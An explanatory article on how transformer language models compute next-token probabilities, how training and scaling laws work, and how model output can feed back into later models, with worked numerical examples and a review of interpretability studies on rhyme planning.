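# How transformer language models are trained and generate text, and what this implies for the growth of their capabilities

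## What a language model is and how its output can feed back

A language model is a computer program that takes text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models. Companies make these models by training a neural network, usually a transformer (a design from 2017), on a very large body of text.

A language model writes by predicting a likely next word, adding it to the text and predicting again. Because its input and output are both text, its output can feed back in several ways. It can return to the same model as input while the answer is still being generated. It can end up in the training text of another model. It can also be computer code that engineers use to build the next model. These loops work differently, and a chatbot processing its own last sentence is not the same as a machine improving itself.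 Each loop therefore has to be examined separately to determine whether it makes models better, by how much, and what gets in the way.

### The working parts

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a widely used university textbook, gives an example in which a language model predicts the next word after "so long and thanks for". The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08, with probabilities close to zero for words like "of" or "wasn't".

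Models work with tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. Most English words are roughly one token each, because the training text contains so much English. Other languages take more tokens per word. For example, the German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy has 12 words and breaks into 27 tokens.

The model turns the text into probabilities using a long list of numbers called weights. (Textbooks also use the term "parameters", which covers the weights and a smaller group of numbers called biases, but "weights" ordinarily means both.) Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens.

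The context is everything the model can read when it makes a prediction. It includes the user's question and whatever the model has already written in reply. It also includes the system prompt, which contains instructions the company places before the conversation and users normally don't see. Claude's system prompt alone is thousands of tokens long, and modern models can read hundreds of thousands of tokens.

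Training sets a language model's weights. The training program goes through real text, compares the model's prediction at each point with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Inference is running the trained model to generate text, and it leaves the weights unchanged. Every chatbot reply is inference, even when the chatbot seems to learn during the conversation. Showing it two or three worked examples may well enable it to do a task it would otherwise have done badly. But as Jurafsky and Martin point out, the examples change only the context and the network's temporary activity, and whatever the model learned from them is lost when the conversation ends.

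A model that predicts text can answer questions mostly because its training text contains many questions followed by answers. Given "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?", a good model puts a high probability on "Charles" and then, once "Charles" is in the context, on "Darwin".

### From the next word to a whole text

A model that gives probabilities for single tokens also gives one for any complete text, by way of a rule from elementary probability, the chain rule. For a text of T tokens, x1 to xT:

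P(x1 … xT) = P(x1) × P(x2 | x1) × P(x3 | x1 x2) × … × P(xT | x1 … xT−1)

The vertical bar means "given". The probability of the whole text is the product, over every position t, of the probability of token xₜ given all the tokens before it.

Take "the cat slept", with invented numbers. Say that a text begins with "the" 5% of the time, that "cat" follows an opening "the" 1% of the time, and that "slept" follows "the cat" 8% of the time. Then

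P(the cat slept) = 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.08 = 0.00004

or 4 in 100,000. Now shuffle the words into "cat the slept". "Cat" might open a text with probability 0.0002, "the" might follow it with probability 0.001, and "slept" might follow "cat the" with probability 0.0001. The product is 0.00000000002, two million times smaller. The three words are the same, and the whole difference comes from what each word has in front of it.

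The chain rule holds exactly for any text and assumes nothing about how language works. The hard part is estimating the probabilities it needs. One obvious method is to count how often one word follows another. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of the same textbook, do this with 9,332 sentences from users of an old restaurant-advice system in Berkeley. The word "i" occurs 2,533 times and "want" follows it 827 times, so the estimated probability of "want" after "i" is 827/2,533, or about 0.33. But "to" never follows "lunch" in those sentences, so a model based only on these counts would give "lunch to go" a probability of zero.

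Longer histories make this much worse. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows ten billion pairs and 10^50 strings of ten. Even the web is too small to give good counts for whole sentences, because people keep producing new ones. The older models in that chapter, n-gram models, avoid the problem by using only the last few words. A transformer uses the whole context and computes the probabilities from its weights instead of a table of counts.

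### Where the word "autoregressive" comes from

Models that generate text this way, with each token depending on the ones before it, are called autoregressive. The term comes from statistics, where regression means estimating one quantity from others. "Auto" means self, so an autoregression estimates the next value in a series from the series' own past values. In a simple autoregression, this year's value is some fraction of last year's, plus some fraction of the value from the year before that, plus a random shock.

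*First (?) Occurrence of Common Terms in Probability and Statistics* (David, 1998) gives a 1938 book by Herman Wold as the presumed first appearance of "autoregression" in print. According to the University of St Andrews' *Earliest Known Uses of Some of the Words of Mathematics (A)*, Wold had in mind the kind of process that Udny Yule had already analysed in a 1927 study of sunspot numbers, and Francis Galton had used the simplest version in 1877 to model inheritance.

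Letters and words can't be multiplied and added like sunspot counts, so applying the same idea to text requires probabilities. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948), the founding paper of information theory, described a source of messages that produces symbols one at a time, with probabilities that depend on the symbols already produced. Shannon called this a Markoff process, after the Russian mathematician, and then tried it on English by hand.

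Shannon started with 26 letters and a space, all equally likely, and got strings like "XFOML RXKHRJFFJUJ". He then made each letter depend on the one before it, and next on the two before it. This last version produced "PONDENOME OF DEMONSTURES OF THE REPTAGIN", which looks like English but contains few real words. When he used whole words, each depending on the previous one, he got "THE HEAD AND IN FRONTAL ATTACK ON AN ENGLISH WRITER", which is nearly a sentence. He noticed that his samples resembled English over about twice the distance he had built into them. For example, when each letter depended only on the one before it, runs of four letters were still usually believable.

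Shannon's procedure is a small autoregressive generator that anyone can run with a novel and a pencil. A person opens the book at random, picks a letter and writes it down. They then open the book at another page, read until they find that letter, and write down the letter that follows it. They repeat the search with the new letter. Each new letter is used to choose the next, while the book stays the same. Shannon stopped at pairs of words because, he wrote, "the labor involved becomes enormous at the next stage".

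### Three ways for output to come back

A chatbot writes its reply with the same loop Shannon carried out with a pencil and a book, in which each piece of output becomes part of the context for the next prediction. Suppose someone asks for a week of dinners and the model writes "Monday: lentil soup". Those words are now in the context, so when the model gets to Thursday, another soup is less likely. The context has changed but the weights have not, just as Shannon's novel stayed the same while his line of letters grew. Some chat products save notes from one conversation and paste them into the context of the next, which makes the effect last longer but still doesn't change the weights.

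The loop can also take in material from outside the model. An agent is a language model that can call other programs, such as a search engine, and the results enter its context along with its own words. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an example in which a model has to find out which devices can control a certain piece of Apple software. It searches for "Front Row" and gets no match, only a list of similar titles. With that list in its context, it searches for "Front Row (software)", finds the page and answers the question. The model did better on its second attempt even though its weights had not changed.

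Feedback through training data does change weights. For example, a hotel owner might have a chatbot write a description of the rooms and put it on the hotel's website, where a crawler copies it some months later. Common Crawl, a nonprofit, publishes snapshots of the web, each containing billions of pages, and developers of open language models train mainly on these. Training then adjusts a later model's weights to predict sentences that an earlier model generated, and quite possibly nobody involved knows it. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook could become another example. They write on its web page that they used Claude Opus 5 to suggest exercises and look for errors, and the book is freely available to crawlers.

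Developers also set up this kind of feedback on purpose. They have a model write two answers to the same question, ask people or another model which is better, and train the model to make the preferred answer more probable. They also give it mathematics problems, check its solutions with a program, and train it to favour the correct ones. In both cases, a person or program judges the output before it affects any weights. The hotel's page, by contrast, passes through filters for duplicates, boilerplate and offensive material, but usually nobody checks whether its description of the rooms is true.

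In all these cases the weights change, either in the same model through further training or in a later model. The network's design and training method can stay the same. The effect appears only after a training run, so the chatbot on the hotel owner's phone is no different the morning after the page goes up.

A language model can help improve later models through research, even if they never train on its output. Suppose an engineer at an AI company asks a model for a program that finds near-identical pages in a collection of training text. The company cleans its data with the program, and the next model comes out somewhat better, though it may never have seen the code. Models can also run experiments, such as many short training runs to compare two settings, and the results guide decisions about the next full-sized run. This work changes the code, the choice of data, and perhaps the network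 design used for a successor, while the weights of the model that helped stay fixed. When each generation of models helps with the next in this way, writers call the process recursive self-improvement, though they disagree about how much of the work people may still be doing for the term to apply.

A single piece of work can feed back in all of these ways. A model inside an AI company writes a program, reads the error message and fixes the bug, which is feedback within an answer. The company records the successful session and trains on it. It also adds the program to the system that prepares data for the next model. The same code affects the context, then the weights, then the recipe, which takes from seconds to many months.

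### What "unbounded" growth can mean

People who expect a great deal from such loops sometimes call the growth unbounded, and skeptics deny it, but the two groups may mean different things. The claim depends first on what is growing. A model in a loop can produce text for as long as it is kept running, so the amount of text has no obvious limit, but the later text may be no better than the earlier text. Even if the growing quantity is ability at some kind of task, "unbounded" has at least three meanings, which some simple arithmetic helps to distinguish.

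Imagine a loop that runs in rounds. The first round adds one unit of ability, and every later round adds r times as much as the round before. (Nobody has an agreed unit of ability; this is only to fix ideas.) After n rounds the total gain is

1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹

If r is 0.5, the gains are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and the total approaches 2 but never reaches it. If r is 0.9, the limit is 10, and the total after ten rounds is about 6.5. If r is 1, each round adds 1, so the total is 10 after ten rounds and eventually passes any given level. If r is 1.5, the total after ten rounds is about 113.

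"No known ceiling" is a claim about what people know. Suppose r = 0.9, and somebody who hasn't been told r sees gains of 1, 0.9 and 0.81 in the first three rounds. They can truthfully say that they know of no ceiling, even though there is one at 10.

Continuing growth means that every new round brings a gain. This is true for every value of r above zero, including those with a low ceiling. So a model can keep improving without ever passing a certain level.

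Growth accelerates when each gain is larger than the last, which in this model requires r above 1. If r stays above 1 permanently, the total quickly passes every level. But r can fall. In the early weeks of an epidemic, r is above 1 and each group of patients infects a larger one, but r then falls as fewer people remain who can still catch the virus. A loop in AI development could follow the same pattern, or it could keep accelerating for a long time. A period of acceleration is good evidence about the rate of growth during that period, but much weaker evidence about where the growth ends.

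## How a transformer computes next-token probabilities

A forward pass is one run of a transformer, from the context to the probabilities for the next token. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the transformer as a translation system, with an encoder that read the source sentence and a decoder that wrote the translation one token at a time. GPT and similar models use only a decoder. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) gives exact pseudocode for both designs. The decoder-only version takes fewer than 50 lines, including training and text generation.

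### From text to vectors

Suppose the context is "the cat slept". A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens and replaces each token with its number in a fixed list, the vocabulary. Tokens could be single characters or whole words. Phuong and Hutter's example sentence, "My grandma makes the best apple pie.", has 36 characters or 7 words. Using characters makes sequences very long, while using only whole words requires a very large vocabulary and leaves no token for a new word. Current models therefore use common whole words and pieces such as "ing" and "pre", and keep single characters in the vocabulary to spell anything else. In "the cat slept", each word is probably one token.

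The network then looks up each token's vector, a list of numbers, in a large table of weights called the embedding matrix. In the basic model of 2017, each vector had 512 numbers. At this stage, "cat" has the same vector in every sentence.

The network adds another vector to each of these vectors, and this one depends only on the token's position. An attention step by itself ignores word order, so without the position vectors, shuffling the earlier tokens would leave its result for the last token unchanged. Vaswani and colleagues built their position vectors from sine and cosine waves, with wavelengths ranging from about 6 tokens to about 63,000. Position vectors learned during training gave them nearly identical results.

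### Attention

Attention moves information from one position to another. The vector for "slept" contains nothing yet about who slept, and the vector for "cat" does. An attention layer multiplies each token's vector by three separate matrices of weights, which produces three shorter vectors called the query, the key and the value. It compares a token's query with the keys of the tokens in the context. The better a key matches, the more of that token's value goes into the result. For all tokens together the formula is

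Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The rows of Q, K and V are the tokens' queries, keys and values, and d is the number of entries in each query or key. Kᵀ is K with its rows and columns swapped, so QKᵀ contains the product of every query with every key. (Phuong and Hutter write vectors as columns, so their version of the formula has the matrices in a different order.)

Softmax is a function that turns any list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. It raises the constant e, about 2.718, to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. For scores of 2, 1 and 0:

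- e² = 7.389, e¹ = 2.718 and e⁰ = 1, which add up to 11.107
- 7.389/11.107 = 0.665, 2.718/11.107 = 0.245 and 1/11.107 = 0.090

A score that is one point higher always gets 2.718 times the share, whatever the other scores are.

Here is a whole attention step for "the cat slept", with invented vectors of two numbers each:

| Token | Query | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
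| cat | (0, 1) | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| slept | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

To update "slept", the layer takes its query, (1, 0), and computes the dot product with each key, which means multiplying matching entries and adding them up:

- with "the": 1×0 + 0×1 = 0
- with "cat": 1×2 + 0×0 = 2
- with "slept": 1×1 + 0×1 = 1

It divides these scores by √2, about 1.414, and gets 0, 1.414 and 0.707. Softmax turns them into weights of 0.140 for "the", 0.576 for "cat" and 0.284 for "slept" itself. (These attention weights change with every context, unlike the trained weights in the matrices.) The result is the weighted sum of the values:

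0.140 × (1, 0) + 0.576 × (0, 2) + 0.284 × (1, 1) = (0.424, 1.436)

More than half of the mixture comes from "cat", so the position of "slept" now carries information about what slept.

Without the division by √2, the scores would have been 0, 2 and 1, and "cat" would have had a weight of 0.665 instead of 0.576. This difference is small, but real queries and keys have more than two entries. Vaswani and colleagues used 64. If the entries are independent and vary around zero with a variance of 1, the dot product has a variance of 64, so scores of 8 or −8 are typical. When one score is 8 points above another, softmax gives it nearly 3,000 times the weight. Almost all the weight then goes to one token, and small changes in the model's parameters barely alter the result, so the gradients used in training are close to zero. Dividing by √64 = 8 brings the typical size of a score back to about 1.

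A layer runs several attention computations, called heads, side by side, each with its own matrices. The basic 2017 model had eight heads per layer. Because each head averages everything it collects into one mixture, having several lets the layer collect different kinds of information from different places. *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, a study of Meta's small Llama-3.2-1B model, describes a "phoneme mover head" that promotes information about the sounds of words during rhyming tasks. The layer joins the results of all its heads and multiplies them by one more matrix.

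### The causal mask

In the example, "slept" was the last token, so it could draw on the whole text. The layer also updates "the" and "cat", but it must prevent them from drawing on later tokens. The whole passage is in the input during training, so if the position of "cat" could collect information from "slept", the network could predict the word after "cat" by copying it.

The causal mask prevents this. Before the softmax, the layer replaces the score for every later token with minus infinity. Since e raised to minus infinity is zero, those tokens get a weight of exactly zero. With the vectors above, the weights become:

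| Position | the | cat | slept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1 | 0 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| cat | 0.670 | 0.330 | 0 | (0.670, 0.660) |
| slept | 0.140 | 0.576 | 0.284 | (0.424, 1.436) |

The result for "cat" would be the same if the text had ended there, or if it had continued with "ran away". This holds in every layer, so the final output at each position is a prediction made only from the tokens up to that point. One forward pass over a training passage of 1,001 tokens therefore gives 1,000 predictions whose correct answers are already known. The computer can calculate them all at once because the real text supplies every earlier token, so no prediction depends on the result of another.

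Speed was one of the main reasons for the transformer's design. The leading translation systems before 2017 used recurrent networks, which need the result at one token before they can start on the next. Vaswani and colleagues trained their larger model in three and a half days on eight graphics processors, and it beat the best earlier systems on both translation tests.

Generation still has to go in order, since the model can't process tokens it hasn't written yet. But because the mask keeps new tokens from affecting earlier positions, software can store the keys and values from those positions and reuse them.

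### The rest of the network

After attention, each position's vector goes through a small feed-forward network on its own. In the original version this is

FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

The network multiplies the vector by a matrix that expands it from 512 numbers to 2,048. It replaces the negative numbers with zero, then multiplies the result by a second matrix that reduces it back to 512 numbers. Without the zeroing, the two multiplications would be equivalent to a single one. GPT-2 uses a smoother function instead. All positions in a layer share the same feed-forward weights, but each layer has its own.

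The model adds the outputs of attention and the feed-forward network to the vectors that went into them, rather than replacing those vectors. This is called a residual connection. The vector for "slept" therefore accumulates additions as it passes through the network. Layers also rescale the numbers to keep them in a steady range.

Attention and a feed-forward network together form one layer. The model has a series of these layers, each with its own weights, and each layer works on the output of the one before it. The original 2017 transformer's decoder had 6 layers, while Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, has 26. Once the vector for "slept" contains information about the cat, for example, a later layer can combine it with other information about the sentence from earlier layers.

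After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an unembedding matrix, which gives one score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are called logits, and softmax turns them into probabilities. For example, if the vocabulary had only three tokens, and after "the cat slept" the model scored "on" at 2, "all" at 1 and "the" at 0, their probabilities would be 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The forward pass ends with the probabilities, and a separate procedure picks the next token.

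### What newer models change

Attention takes a lot of computation for long texts because it compares every token with every earlier one. A text of 1,000 tokens has about 500,000 such pairs, and a text of 10,000 has about 50 million. Vaswani and colleagues already suggested limiting attention to a neighbourhood around each position. The computation then grows in proportion to the length of the text, but information from further back has to pass through several layers to reach a token. GPT-3, from 2020, used a form of sparse attention in which each token draws on only part of the context. Many newer models also use forms of attention that need less computation in some or all of their layers.

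Another common change is the mixture of experts, in which a layer has many feed-forward networks, called experts, instead of one. A small scoring step, the router, selects a few of them for each token. If a layer had 64 experts and used 4, a token would pass through a sixteenth of the layer's feed-forward weights. This lets developers make a model much larger without a matching rise in the computation per token. The idea is older than the transformer, and Vaswani and colleagues included a mixture-of-experts system among the models they compared theirs with. Both changes alter the resources a forward pass needs and the amount of knowledge the weights can hold, but the model still takes a context as input and outputs a list of probabilities for the next token.

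### Whether the network represents later words

Each forward pass outputs probabilities for a single token, but a good prediction of that token can depend on a later one. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the next word should be "an" because the word after it will probably be "accountant". People often overlook this dependence when they say that a language model considers only the next word.

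A transformer can also prepare for later tokens. Attention at a later position can use keys and values from every earlier position, so something the network computes early in a sentence can help it predict a token several words later. Training can favour such preparation when it improves the later predictions. Finding out whether a network does this requires examining its internal computations as well as its output.

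In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic, their employer, released in October 2024. A single number inside a network is hard to interpret because it usually takes part in many unrelated functions. The team therefore trained a substitute for Claude's feed-forward layers. It consists of 30 million components called features, only a few of which are active at a time. The team labelled features by reading the texts that activate them most. They then traced which features had contributed to a given output, and tested the explanation by strengthening or suppressing those features in Claude itself.

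In a simple case, researchers gave Claude the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". Features for Texas were active during the forward pass, though "Texas" never appeared in the text. When the researchers replaced these features with ones for California, Claude's answer changed to "Sacramento", which shows that the forward pass used the state as an intermediate step.

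To study planning, researchers asked Claude for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for the sound of "grab it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" on the newline token between the lines, before Claude had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected Claude to improvise, looking for a word that rhymed and made sense only when it reached the end of the line. When they traced back from the word "like", in the middle of the line, they found that the same "rabbit" features had contributed to it, so the planned rhyme had helped shape the comparison leading up to it.

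The interventions support this account. When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They also suppressed both words and added a feature for "green" from another poem, which changed the final word only when they did it at the newline. In a random sample of 25 poems, they injected either "rabbit" or "green", and Claude ended the line with the injected word 70% of the time. For instance, after a first line ending in "gentle light", it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The line is fluent but doesn't rhyme, so the injected word had overridden the rhyme and shaped the words before it.

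This is strong evidence for the poems where the method worked, but the method has large gaps. Lindsey and colleagues say it gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and their published examples are a biased sample of successes. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems. In the others, there may have been no plan, or the substitute network may have missed it. The substitute reproduces Claude imperfectly and uses Claude's attention weights without explaining them. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment because they don't have Claude's weights or the 30 million features.

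### Tests on other models

Researchers have since looked for planning in open models, whose weights anyone can download. Their results conflict, partly because they use different standards for what counts as planning.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026) define planning strictly in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. The model must have an internal representation that causes a particular later word (forward planning), and that representation must also shape the words in between so that the later word fits (backward planning). They tested Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. Ameisen works at Anthropic and took part in the Claude study.

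On sentences like the one about the accountant, the two smallest models always chose "a". The 14-billion-parameter model got "an" right more than 80% of the time, and its features for "accountant" were active before it wrote the article. Turning these features off made "an" less likely, and turning them up in sentences where a model had failed made it more likely. The "accountant" feature might simply raise the score of "an" directly, because the two often appear together. To check, Hanna and Ameisen froze the network's other features and turned up "accountant" again. The effect was much weaker, so much of it must normally pass through intermediate features that promote the right article, which means the network was planning, though only one word beyond the next.

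Unlike Claude, the larger Qwen3 models began the second line of a couplet with little sign of a plan. Near the end of the line, features that detect an approaching line ending caused attention to retrieve the sound of the first line's last word. Given "Fury burns where calm once stayed", the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid", and the "-ayed" sound arrived about halfway through.

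Hanna and Ameisen then changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, while the largest normally rhymed correctly about 60% of the time. But the words leading up to the new rhyme didn't suit it any better than the words of the original line had. So the stored rhyme affected the ending, but there was little evidence that the models chose earlier words to fit it. In a few couplets, the models did prepare for a word shortly before writing it. For example, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night".

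Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights in *What's the plan?* and reached a much broader conclusion, calling implicit planning a universal mechanism. They used a simpler method, taking a model's average internal vector for first lines that end in one rhyme, subtracting the average for another rhyme, and adding the difference to the model's vector at the end of a first line. Without this addition, Gemma 2 9B followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they pushed it towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", changing words before the rhyme as well.

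But the push changed the rhyme consistently when Maar and colleagues applied it to the last word of the first line, which is the word the model has to rhyme with. If attention returns to that word near the end of the second line, as in Qwen3, changing its vector will change the rhyme even if the model has planned nothing.

Further evidence from Maar and colleagues partly addresses this. They gave each model its own second lines without the first line or the final word, and had it fill in the missing word. Every model chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. So the lines do lead towards their rhymes, but the last few words before the gap could be enough to produce this effect. A phrase like "bathed in a golden" suggests "light" regardless of when the model selected that word.

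Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, distinguish information that is present in a model from information that the model uses. They first trained a simple classifier to predict the coming rhyme from the vector at the newline, which worked well in the largest Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models. But attention could have copied the rhyme to the newline without anything later depending on it. So they ran each model on two poems with different rhymes and replaced one poem's newline vector with the other's.

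In Gemma-3-27B, the swap changed the rhyme in up to 63% of completions, depending on the layer. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B it did almost nothing, while swapping the vector at the rhyme word itself worked in every layer. Ma and Rui traced most of the effect in Gemma to five attention heads that carry the rhyme from the last word to the newline. Their main test used only five pairs of prompts, and the 95% confidence interval around the 63% runs from 48% to 78%. That uncertainty is far too small to explain the difference between Gemma and the other two models.

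*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) is the most direct challenge to the Claude result. Jacopin repeated the poem interventions on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights, and intervening at the newline never changed the rhyme. In Gemma 2 2B, adding a feature for "around" at the newline made "around" the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples, but the line kept its original rhyme, as in "Around the beach he soon found out", written for a poem that rhymed with "about".

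Jacopin had to use a different method from Anthropic's to find the features, and it favours those that promote a word for immediate output. The search might have missed a plan stored in another form, so he also replaced the entire newline vector in Gemma 2 2B, at every layer, with one from a poem that rhymed differently. The rhyme switched in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when he changed nothing. He describes this as a boundary condition rather than a refutation, because the models are far smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku.

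These results show that a next-token predictor can represent more than the next word. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma-3-27B both use information about a rhyme before they start the line that contains it, and even Qwen3-14B prepares for a noun when it picks an article. But the distances are short. A line of these poems is roughly six to ten words long, and none of the experiments tested for a plan covering a paragraph or an argument. In ordinary prose, Ma and Rui's classifier predicted the token eight places ahead no better than a guess based only on how common each token is. A model could still have a looser plan, such as a topic or a conclusion, that doesn't fix any exact word.

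A model's size seems to affect whether it plans, but doesn't determine it. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model showed no causal plan at the newline, while a Gemma model less than half its size did. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning is hard to learn, so models learn it only after exhausting simpler ways to improve their predictions. Ordinary training may also do little to encourage planning. If a model fails to prepare for "accountant" and predicts "a", the training text supplies the correct "an" anyway, so the model never has to continue from its own mistake. In reinforcement learning on text the model wrote itself, nothing corrects the mistake this way, and they think this may encourage planning more. If they are right, the largest current models, which have had a lot of this training, may plan further ahead than any model in these experiments.

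## How training sets the weights and what scale buys

A new model starts with random weights, so its predictions are useless. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, it gives each token a probability of roughly 1 in 100,000, whatever the context. Pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, adjusts the weights until the predictions fit a very large body of text, without programmers entering any grammar or facts.

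### One training step

Suppose the training text contains "the cat slept all day". With the causal mask, one forward pass predicts every token in it from the true text before that token. Even if the model gives "on" the highest probability after "the cat slept", it still makes its next prediction from "the cat slept all". Engineers call this teacher forcing, by analogy with a teacher who gives the right answer after each question so that one mistake doesn't spoil the next answer. A chatbot writing a reply has no true text to follow, so it has to continue from its own choices.

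The program scores each prediction with the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true next token. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.61. The untrained model, which gives each of 100,000 tokens the same probability, has a loss of about 11.5. The loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, so a model that gave "lunch to go" a probability of zero would have an infinite loss on any text containing those words.

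For a text of T tokens, the program takes the average:

L = −(1/T) × [ln P(x1) + ln P(x2 | x1) + … + ln P(xT | x1 … xT−1)]

By the chain rule, the sum in brackets is the logarithm of the probability of the whole text, so lowering the loss means making the training text more probable. It also requires accurate probabilities, not just a correct top guess. If "all" follows "the cat slept" in 30% of cases, a model gets the lowest average loss by giving it a probability of 0.3.

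Take the three-token vocabulary again, with scores of 2 for "on", 1 for "all" and 0 for "the", and probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The true next token is "all", so the loss is −ln 0.245 = 1.41. To reduce it, the program needs the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each number changes. For the scores, the gradient is each token's probability, minus 1 for the true token:

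(0.665, 0.245 − 1, 0.090) = (0.665, −0.755, 0.090)

A positive entry means that raising the score would raise the loss. Gradient descent moves every number opposite to its gradient. A step of size 1 changes the scores to 1.335, 1.755 and −0.090, which raises the probability of "all" from 0.245 to about 0.55 and lowers the loss to 0.60.

Real training can't do this, because the scores exist only while the model is processing that one context. Training has to change the weights that produced them. Say that the final vector for "slept" is (1, 2), and that the unembedding matrix has two weights for each token. Each score is the dot product of the vector with that token's weights. The gradient for a weight is then the gradient for the score times the matching entry of the vector. For "all" that is −0.755 × (1, 2) = (−0.755, −1.510). With a step size of 0.1, the weights change like this:

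| Token | Old weights | Old probability | New weights | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | (0, 1) | 0.665 | (−0.067, 0.867) | 0.519 |
| all | (−1, 1) | 0.245 | (−0.924, 1.151) | 0.388 |
| the | (2, −1) | 0.090 | (1.991, −1.018) | 0.094 |

The layers below used their own weights to compute the vector (1, 2), and backpropagation computes the gradients for those weights. It starts at the loss and works back through the network one operation at a time, using the chain rule from calculus. In the example, the gradient for the vector is (0.935, −0.180), so a slightly smaller first entry would have lowered the loss. Backpropagation uses those two numbers to compute the gradients for the last layer's weights, then continues layer by layer to the embedding matrix. One backward pass gives a gradient for every weight in the model.

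The program averages the gradients over a large batch of text before it changes the weights. The learning rate, which is usually very small, sets the size of each change. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used learning rates of at most 0.0002 and reduced them tenfold over each run. In one experiment, each batch held half a million tokens.

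A model uses the same weights in every context, so a change that makes "all" more likely after "the cat slept" also alters its predictions about dogs, tax law and Python code. Because training averages over many examples, a change that helps in one place and hurts in a thousand others won't last. The changes that accumulate are mostly ones that help across many texts, which is a large part of why a model can handle sentences it has never seen.

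Pretraining produces a base model, which is awkward to talk to. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may well continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", because lists of quiz questions are common on the web. Instruction tuning teaches the model to answer such questions. Developers collect instructions paired with good replies, written by people or other models, and continue training on them with the same cross-entropy loss, usually counting only the tokens of the reply. This dataset is tiny compared with the pretraining text, and the model mostly draws on knowledge it already has. Developers then usually apply reinforcement learning, which trains the model on judgments of its own output.

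### Scaling laws

The loss a model reaches depends mainly on the number of weights, N, and the number of training tokens, D. These two numbers also determine the amount of computation, C, that training takes. For each token, the forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass takes about four. C is therefore about 6 × N × D operations.

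A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates the loss to these quantities. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed that loss falls predictably as model size grows over many orders of magnitude. They estimated that a developer with ten times as much computation should make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Companies followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both trained on about 300 billion tokens, which for Gopher was only about one token per weight.

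Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, trained more than 400 models and concluded instead that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. With ten times as much computation, the model should be about 3.2 times larger and trained on about 3.2 times as much text. They attributed much of the disagreement to the learning rate. Kaplan's team had planned every run for the same number of tokens and used losses from partway through to estimate the results of shorter runs. The learning rate is still high at that point, so the loss is worse than it would be in a run planned to end there. Kaplan's team also used much smaller models, many with fewer than 100 million weights.

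Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training a model a quarter of Gopher's size on more than four times as much text, using roughly the same amount of computation. This model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per weight. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tests and needed far less computation to run.

Their formula for the loss is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

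with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. A/N^α is the loss from having a finite model, and B/D^β is the loss from having finite training text. For Chinchilla, these are 0.083 and 0.163:

L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94

With ten times the weights and ten times the text, which takes a hundred times the computation, they shrink to 0.038 and 0.086:

L = 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 = 1.81

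Another hundredfold increase in computation would bring the loss to 1.75, and one more would bring it to 1.72. The three reductions are about 0.12, 0.06 and 0.03. Each halves the remaining distance to E, so the formula behaves like the loop with r = 0.5, except that each round takes a hundred times as much computation as the one before.

E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. Hoffmann and colleagues interpret it as the entropy of natural text, which no predictor could remove. If a story reports a coin toss, even a perfect predictor can give "heads" only a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. People's names, choices of synonym and changes of subject are also partly unpredictable. At a loss of 1.69, the typical probability of the true token is e^−1.69, or 0.18, so even an ideal predictor would usually be quite unsure of the next token.

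### Correcting the constants

The exact numbers deserve less trust than the shape of the formula. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, noticed that the published constants contradict Chinchilla's own design. For a fixed amount of computation, the best split between size and text satisfies

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

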